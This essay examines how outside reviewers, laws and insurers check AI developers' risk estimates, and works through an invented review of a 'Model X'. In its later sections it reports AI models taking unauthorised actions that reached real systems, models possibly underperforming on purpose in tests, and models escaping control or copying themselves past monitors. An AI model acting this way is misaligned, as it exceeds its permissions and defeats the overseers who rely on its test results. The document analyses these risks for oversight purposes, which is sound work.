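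In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its building also hosted some of them. In its November reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's public wording and questioned whether the company had missed its own threshold, which weakens the charge that METR was too close to it. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence anyone else could see, which supports the point about authority.

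### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to the largest developers.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
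|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Yes, but it can be in words | An assessment, with no number required | An assessment, with no number required |
| Method | The company's choice, but it must be "state of the art" | The developer's own | The developer's own |
| Outside review | Tests by independent evaluators, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Disclosure | Full report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary if necessary | Public framework and reports | Public framework and reports |

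The code is the only one of the three that calls for a probability and a severity for each risk. Signatories can give these as a distribution, a score or a description, so two companies could both comply with estimates that a reviewer couldn't compare. The code also requires outside evaluators to test a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. These evaluators test what the model can do, but the code does not call for them to check how the company turned the results into a risk estimate, so that job falls to the AI Office. Signatories must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

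SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It sets no threshold for how probable such an incident must be for the risk to count as material. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing these risks, summarise its assessments when it releases a new model, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. For models it uses internally, it must also send risk summaries to the state's emergency services office.

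SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from its published documents, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the originals for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An investigator could later compare the original with the published version, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, mostly follows California's law. Its main addition is an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, New York's insurance regulator. The office will report on developers each year, but the Act does not require it to certify their risk estimates.

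Both state laws depend on frameworks that developers write for themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which covered how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and oversees risks. These scores make the frameworks comparable, but a developer could score well for promising to estimate a risk carefully and still estimate it badly.

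### Insurers as regulators

An insurer that has to pay for a harm has a reason to estimate it well, so some people hope insurers could check developers where the law does not. Insurers currently have less information than METR. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned about restricted models and weak benchmarks. An insurer cannot test a model that a developer offers only to selected customers, and it cannot work out from a benchmark score how many claims to expect. Some insurers may avoid the risk. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from Verisk has let liability insurers exclude claims that arise from generative AI.

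The dispute over regulation by insurance predates the concern about AI. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do some of a regulator's work by charging careless customers more, requiring precautions and inspecting whether customers take them. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have too little incentive to do this. For example, an insurer that pays for safety research may find that its competitors benefit too.

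A further problem is that policies have limits, so an insurer covers only part of a catastrophic loss. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and its policy pays up to $1 billion. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year for the smaller loss and $1 million for the larger one. The expected harm to society is $10 million a year from the smaller loss and $1 billion from the larger one. A safeguard that halves the chance of the larger loss is therefore worth $500 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer.

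Insurance could still help if the same safeguards prevent both kinds of loss. Better protection against model theft might do so, since a thief could use the model for fraud or for something much worse. Insurance would help less with risks that produce no ordinary claims first, such as a loss of control over AI. A government could promise to pay for losses above the limit, as the United States does for terrorism, but the government would then carry the largest risk and need its own way to check the estimate. Competition could also weaken insurers' discipline during quiet years, as Clark warned for hurricanes.

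### How AI review compares with public model review

Florida applies the same 38 standards to every hurricane model, whereas each AI evaluator negotiates a separate scope with each developer. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's published standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. AEF-1 does not specify how good a risk estimate has to be.

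Developers' results are also hard to compare. The closest thing to a common exercise is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside those companies would act against their developers' intentions. Repeating the exercise would show changes over time. It could also include a form like Florida's, on which every developer reports its rate of progress using the same index and starting date. Without such a form, two developers with identical data could report 1.4 and 1.9 because one compared its progress with the whole industry's and the other only with its own past models.

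Florida hires and pays the reviewers, and insurers cannot use a vendor's model in rate filings if the vendor refuses the review. OpenAI, by contrast, approves the individual Transluce staff who will examine it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would stop a developer that ended an evaluator's access from releasing models. California's procedure for wildfire models is closer to the AI case because vendors can also withdraw, but an official still runs the review.

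Insurance and AI reviews differ most in who sees trade secrets. Florida's commissioners, who are public officials, examine a vendor's secrets in a closed session before they vote. Anthropic refused to show its evidence to members of Parliament, and OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce sends the full findings to a committee of its own foundation's board. A developer could instead give the unredacted report to a regulator under a duty of confidentiality. An earlier review offers a partial substitute, in which METR (2026) judged the scope of Anthropic's redactions and whether it agreed with the reasons for them. Readers then learn whether an outsider found the secrecy reasonable, but they still cannot check the conclusion.

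METR's reviews also lack an expiry date. Its verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared 113 days later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously would have in seven months. A "low" risk rating in July is little evidence about the models in use in November. Reviewers should name the models they cover, as METR did, and state what event would invalidate the review, such as the internal release of a more capable model.

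In other respects, AI review does better than Florida's. METR spent roughly 140 working days at Anthropic, while the five reviewers who visited Verisk spent about 20 on site in total. METR also said whether it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, whereas Florida's Professional Team verifies information and leaves that judgement to the commission.

The greatest advantage is access while a developer is still building and using a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished version shortly before release comes too late for some of the worst risks. A model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, and the danger can depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who stays inside the company can also learn when employees start using each new model. Brinsa considered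 that date one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment, because some of the models were never released, and anyone who watched only public launches would not have known that those models were already helping to build the next ones.

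## A worked review of an AI risk estimate

An invented case shows how a reviewer could combine the methods described so far. A developer wants to release an AI system called Model X, and a public agency has to decide whether to allow it. The agency is concerned about cyberattacks that use Model X and cause more than $10 billion of damage, and its limit for these is 1.5% a year. Three parties have estimated the yearly rate with the same formula:

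yearly rate = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a successful attack causes over $10 billion of damage

This is a shortened version of the formula that Murray and colleagues use, with a damage threshold in place of average damage. All the figures for Model X are invented.

| Party | Serious attempts a year | Chance of success | Chance of exceeding $10 billion | Yearly rate |
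|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Outside evaluator | 20 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Insurance modeller | 40 | 5% | 2% | 4% |

In insurers' terms, such an attack is roughly a 500-year event on the developer's figures and a 25-year event on the modeller's.

### Step 1: Fix the question

The agency starts with a definition that all three parties must use. An attack counts if the attackers used Model X for at least one stage and the worldwide damage, insured or not, exceeds $10 billion within a year. The estimate covers 2027 and version 1.0 of Model X, with its filters against cyber misuse switched on. It assumes that nobody has stolen the model.

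The definition of an attempt can change the estimate before anyone discusses the evidence. Suppose the insurance modeller's first draft had 80 attempts because it counted each company targeted in a campaign as a separate attempt. Counting each campaign once reduced the number to 40. Without this correction, the modeller's estimate would have been 8%, and the agency would have mistaken a difference in counting for a disagreement about attackers.

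The parties must also assume the same safeguards, because tests often leave them out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that models in cybersecurity tests normally run without the safeguards of the released versions. A success rate from such a test is appropriate for an estimate that assumes attackers have bypassed the safeguards, but it would be too high for the definition used here.

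Finally, the agency must say whether its limit applies to all attacks that use Model X or only to those that Model X makes possible. Some attackers would have succeeded without Model X and use it only to save time. The agency applies the limit to all attacks that use Model X. These are easier to count, but the total includes some damage that Model X did not cause.

### Step 2: Find the source of the gap

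The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest. The chance of success differs by a factor of 5, and the other two inputs each differ by a factor of 2. On a log scale, the chance of success accounts for 54% of the gap (log 5 ÷ log 20) and each of the others for 23%, so the reviewers examine the chance of success first. If the developer accepted a 5% chance of success, its estimate would rise to 1% and match the evaluator's.

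Reviewers have to repeat this calculation for every case. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about ransomware, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities have no upper limit equivalent to the 100% cap on probabilities.

The gap also shows only where the parties differ, not which of them is wrong. The evaluator and the modeller may both have taken 5% from the same source, in which case the gap would not show an error in that figure.

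Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with very different totals can still be useful if they agree on which safeguards help most. All three parties would prefer a safeguard that halves the chance of success to one that prevents a quarter of the attempts. But that agreement follows from multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and would hold for any figures, so it isn't evidence that the estimates are sound.

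### Step 3: Pool the estimates

The arithmetic mean of the three estimates is 1.73%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean is 0.93%. Only the arithmetic mean exceeds the 1.5% limit. The agency therefore has to choose a pooling rule before it receives the estimates, or each party can argue for the rule that gives the result it wants. It must also decide in advance whose estimates to include. A fourth estimate of 0.2%, perhaps from a consultant the developer hired, would reduce the arithmetic mean to 1.35%, below the limit.

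Suppose the agency chose the arithmetic mean because the parties disagree about how attackers behave and any of them could be right. The modeller's estimate then makes up 77% of the total, and the mean exceeds the limit only if that estimate is above 3.3%. The reviewers should check this estimate as carefully as the developer's, especially if the modeller's clients sell cyber insurance and would benefit from a high figure.

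### Step 4: Test the chance of success

The agency hires testers who had no part in the estimates. The testers use Model X, with its filters on, to attack copies of computer systems that a serious attacker might target. Each party records its prediction beforehand, as Murray and colleagues hope to do for trials of AI-assisted hacking. The developer expects one success in 100 attempts, and the other parties expect five.

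The testers succeed four times in 100. This result is about 12 times as likely if the true chance of success is 5% as if it is 1%. The 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, which narrowly excludes the developer's figure. The table shows the yearly rates when all three parties use the same chance of success.

| Chance of success | Developer | Evaluator | Modeller | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
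|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 1.73% | 1% | 0.93% |
| 4%, the test result | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.27% |
| 3%, if one fewer attempt had succeeded | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.95% |
| 1.1%, low end of the interval | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 9.9%, high end of the interval | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The test shows that the developer's figure was probably much too low, yet the arithmetic mean falls from 1.73% to 1.6% because using 4% also reduces the modeller's estimate, which has the most influence on the mean. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 20-fold to fourfold. The number of attempts and the chance of exceeding $10 billion each account for half of the remaining gap, so the reviewers would examine those next.

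The mean is still above the 1.5% limit, but only slightly. It reaches the limit when the chance of success is 3.75%, so one fewer success would have reversed the decision. A larger test would help, but if the true chance were 4%, it would take more than 20,000 attempts to show reliably that it was above 3.75%.

The parties could also combine the test result with their original judgements instead of replacing them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends Bayesian methods for combining expert judgement with limited data. Suppose each party gives its original figure as much weight as 100 test attempts. The developer's chance of success becomes (1 + 4) ÷ 200, or 2.5%, and the others' becomes 4.5%. The mean yearly rate is then 1.67%, which is also above the limit. With three successes instead of four, it would have been 1.47%,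 just below the limit. The choice of method doesn't affect the decision here, but it could in another case, so the agency should choose the method in advance too.

### Step 5: Write the finding

The agency publishes its finding in a fixed format, which other reviewers could use as a template.

| Part | Entry for Model X |
|---|---|
| Scope | Attacks in 2027 that use Model X 1.0, with its cyber filters on, and cause over $10 billion of damage |
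| Result | 1.6% a year, above the 1.5% limit. The developer must add safeguards before release |
| Range | 0.8% to 3.2% across the parties, or 0.2% to 7.9% allowing for chance in the test. Errors in the other two factors could make the range wider |
| Dissent | The developer expects real defenders to reduce the chance of success to 2%. If so, the mean is 0.8%, below the limit |
| Confidential material | Reviewers read the test logs and the developer's records of misuse. They did not see the claims data behind the modeller's 2% chance of exceeding $10 billion |
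| Changes that void it | A new version, the theft of the model, a change or failure in its filters, or a serious attack by a route outside the formula |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 |

The decision depends on confidential claims data that the reviewers have not seen. If the data supported 1% instead of 2%, the modeller's estimate would fall to 1.6% and the mean to 1.07%, below the limit. The reviewers should ask to see the data in confidence before the agency acts. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees a risk model's general conclusions and trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details.

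Existing reviews contain wording that could be used in this part of the template. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied only on Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. They also state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without that statement, readers might have assumed that all the hidden evidence supported the same conclusion.

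The list of changes that void the finding follows the workshop's view that new evidence should trigger an update, regardless of schedule. A developer might prefer a finding that also covers its next models. According to METR's review, Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot risk report that its assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. This avoids repeating a review after every small update, but someone has to check that each new model falls within the scope.

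The expiry date should depend on how close the result is to the limit and how fast the risk may grow. Suppose the mean had been 1.2% and the agency had approved the release. If the risk doubled every six months, it would pass the 1.5% limit in about two months, so a six-month approval would be too long. A finding above the limit can safely last longer, because further growth would only strengthen the case for restrictions.

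If the agency revises its finding, it should keep the old one available. METR published both the original and the updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, with an appendix on the differences.

### How the review could still fail

All three parties assume that Model X's filters are always on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real case in which such an assumption was false from May 2025 to April 2026. Suppose Model X's filters stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but do not run on one type of account, and attackers find out. The chance of success then doubles to 8%, and the mean yearly rate to 3.2%. The highest estimate is still four times the lowest, so comparing the estimates would not reveal the error. The testers would miss it too if they used ordinary accounts. Reviewers would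 have to check the logs for each type of account to see whether the filters had run.

The parties could also make the same mistake about what Model X can do. Evaluators may not try hard enough to bring out its abilities, or the model may deliberately underperform in tests. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would raise the estimates in every risk model at once and matter more than any other input.

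The formula could also leave out a route to harm, because it starts with an attacker. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems, and none involved an attacker. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. None of these incidents came close to $10 billion of damage, but they show that unauthorised access can happen without an attacker.

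Modellers can allow for unlisted routes by adding a "leak" term to the total. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. Any value is a guess, but zero is almost certainly too low. If unlisted routes add 0.5 percentage points to each party's estimate for Model X, the arithmetic mean rises from 1.6% to 2.1% and the geometric mean from 1.27% to 1.84%, so the geometric mean now exceeds the limit too.

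Finally, the risk could jump before the finding expires. A new version of Model X would void the finding, but attackers could also write software that makes version 1.0 much more effective. Suppose that, three months into a six-month finding, such software doubles the chance of success and raises the number of attempts by half. The yearly rate then triples from 1.6% to 4.8%, and the expected number of catastrophic attacks over the six months is 0.016 instead of the 0.008 the finding implied.

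The agency might try to catch such a jump by voiding the finding if Model X's score on a cyber benchmark rises by ten points. That rule could never take effect if the score was already 95%, because it could rise by only five. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability as a limitation of its own assessment. The agency could reduce the danger by repeating the test every month with the best attack software available.

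### The same steps for loss of control

Suppose the agency also wants to know how often Model X will escape human control and cause a catastrophe. It can complete step 1 by defining the event as one in which people cannot shut down the system for a month while it does more than $10 billion of damage. But unlike with cyberattacks, the agency has no baseline rate for such events without AI.

For step 2, three parties divide the rate into the number of serious incidents per year and the chance that a serious incident becomes a catastrophe. A serious incident is one in which a model exceeds its instructions and affects real systems. These figures are also invented.

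| Party | Serious incidents a year | Chance of catastrophe per incident | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Outside evaluator | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Research group | 20 | 1% | 20% |

The highest estimate is 2,000 times the lowest, and the chance of catastrophe per incident accounts for 91% of the gap on a log scale. The agency can also do the arithmetic in step 3. The arithmetic mean is 7%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean is 0.58%.

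The procedure stops giving usable numbers at step 4. Reviewers can at least collect evidence about the number of incidents, but the results depend heavily on which cases they count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. In a separate investigation, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents of unauthorised access, or about one per 120 million transcripts.

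The two rates are not directly comparable. The institute tested the model with internet access, a hacking task and the model's safeguards off, whereas the larger search covered many kinds of activity and looked for more specific incidents. Neither rate shows how often Model X would cause incidents in ordinary use, but a developer could measure that by monitoring how its customers use the model.

No comparable measurement exists for the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. Suppose 50 incidents occur and none becomes a catastrophe. The probability of that outcome is 61% under the research group's estimate, 95% under the evaluator's and almost 100% under the developer's, so the record would barely help to distinguish between estimates that differ a thousandfold. Testers cannot let a real incident continue to see how it ends. They can test parts of the process, such as whether monitors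 notice a model copying itself, but Jackson and colleagues know of no list of stages for loss of control comparable to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattackers' methods.

The agency should therefore not compare the 7% mean with its limit. The research group's untested estimate makes up 95% of that mean, which would be about 0.5% without it. In the cyber case, a test of 100 attempts at least showed that the developer's figure was probably too low.

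Developers describe this kind of risk in words. In its August report, Anthropic called the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) "low", and severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". An earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Mythos Preview, rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Such words can show that a developer thinks the risk is rising, but no one can multiply them together or compare them with a limit of 1.5%.

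The agency can still write a finding in step 5, but in this one it would report the number of incidents and the amount of use they came from, list the parties' estimates without pooling them, and explain why the parties disagree about escalation. Touzet and colleagues rank risk analyses from level 1, which only identifies the worst case, to level 5, which gives the probability of each level of harm and the confidence in those probabilities. A finding on loss of control would be much closer to level 1.

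The agency would have to base its decision on something it can test. For example, it could allow the release only if monitors catch a specified share of staged escape attempts. The finding could still have an expiry date and a list of changes that void it, since neither requires a probability. When METR assessed four developers' internal AI systems in February and March 2026, it expected AI agents operating without permission to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late in the year.
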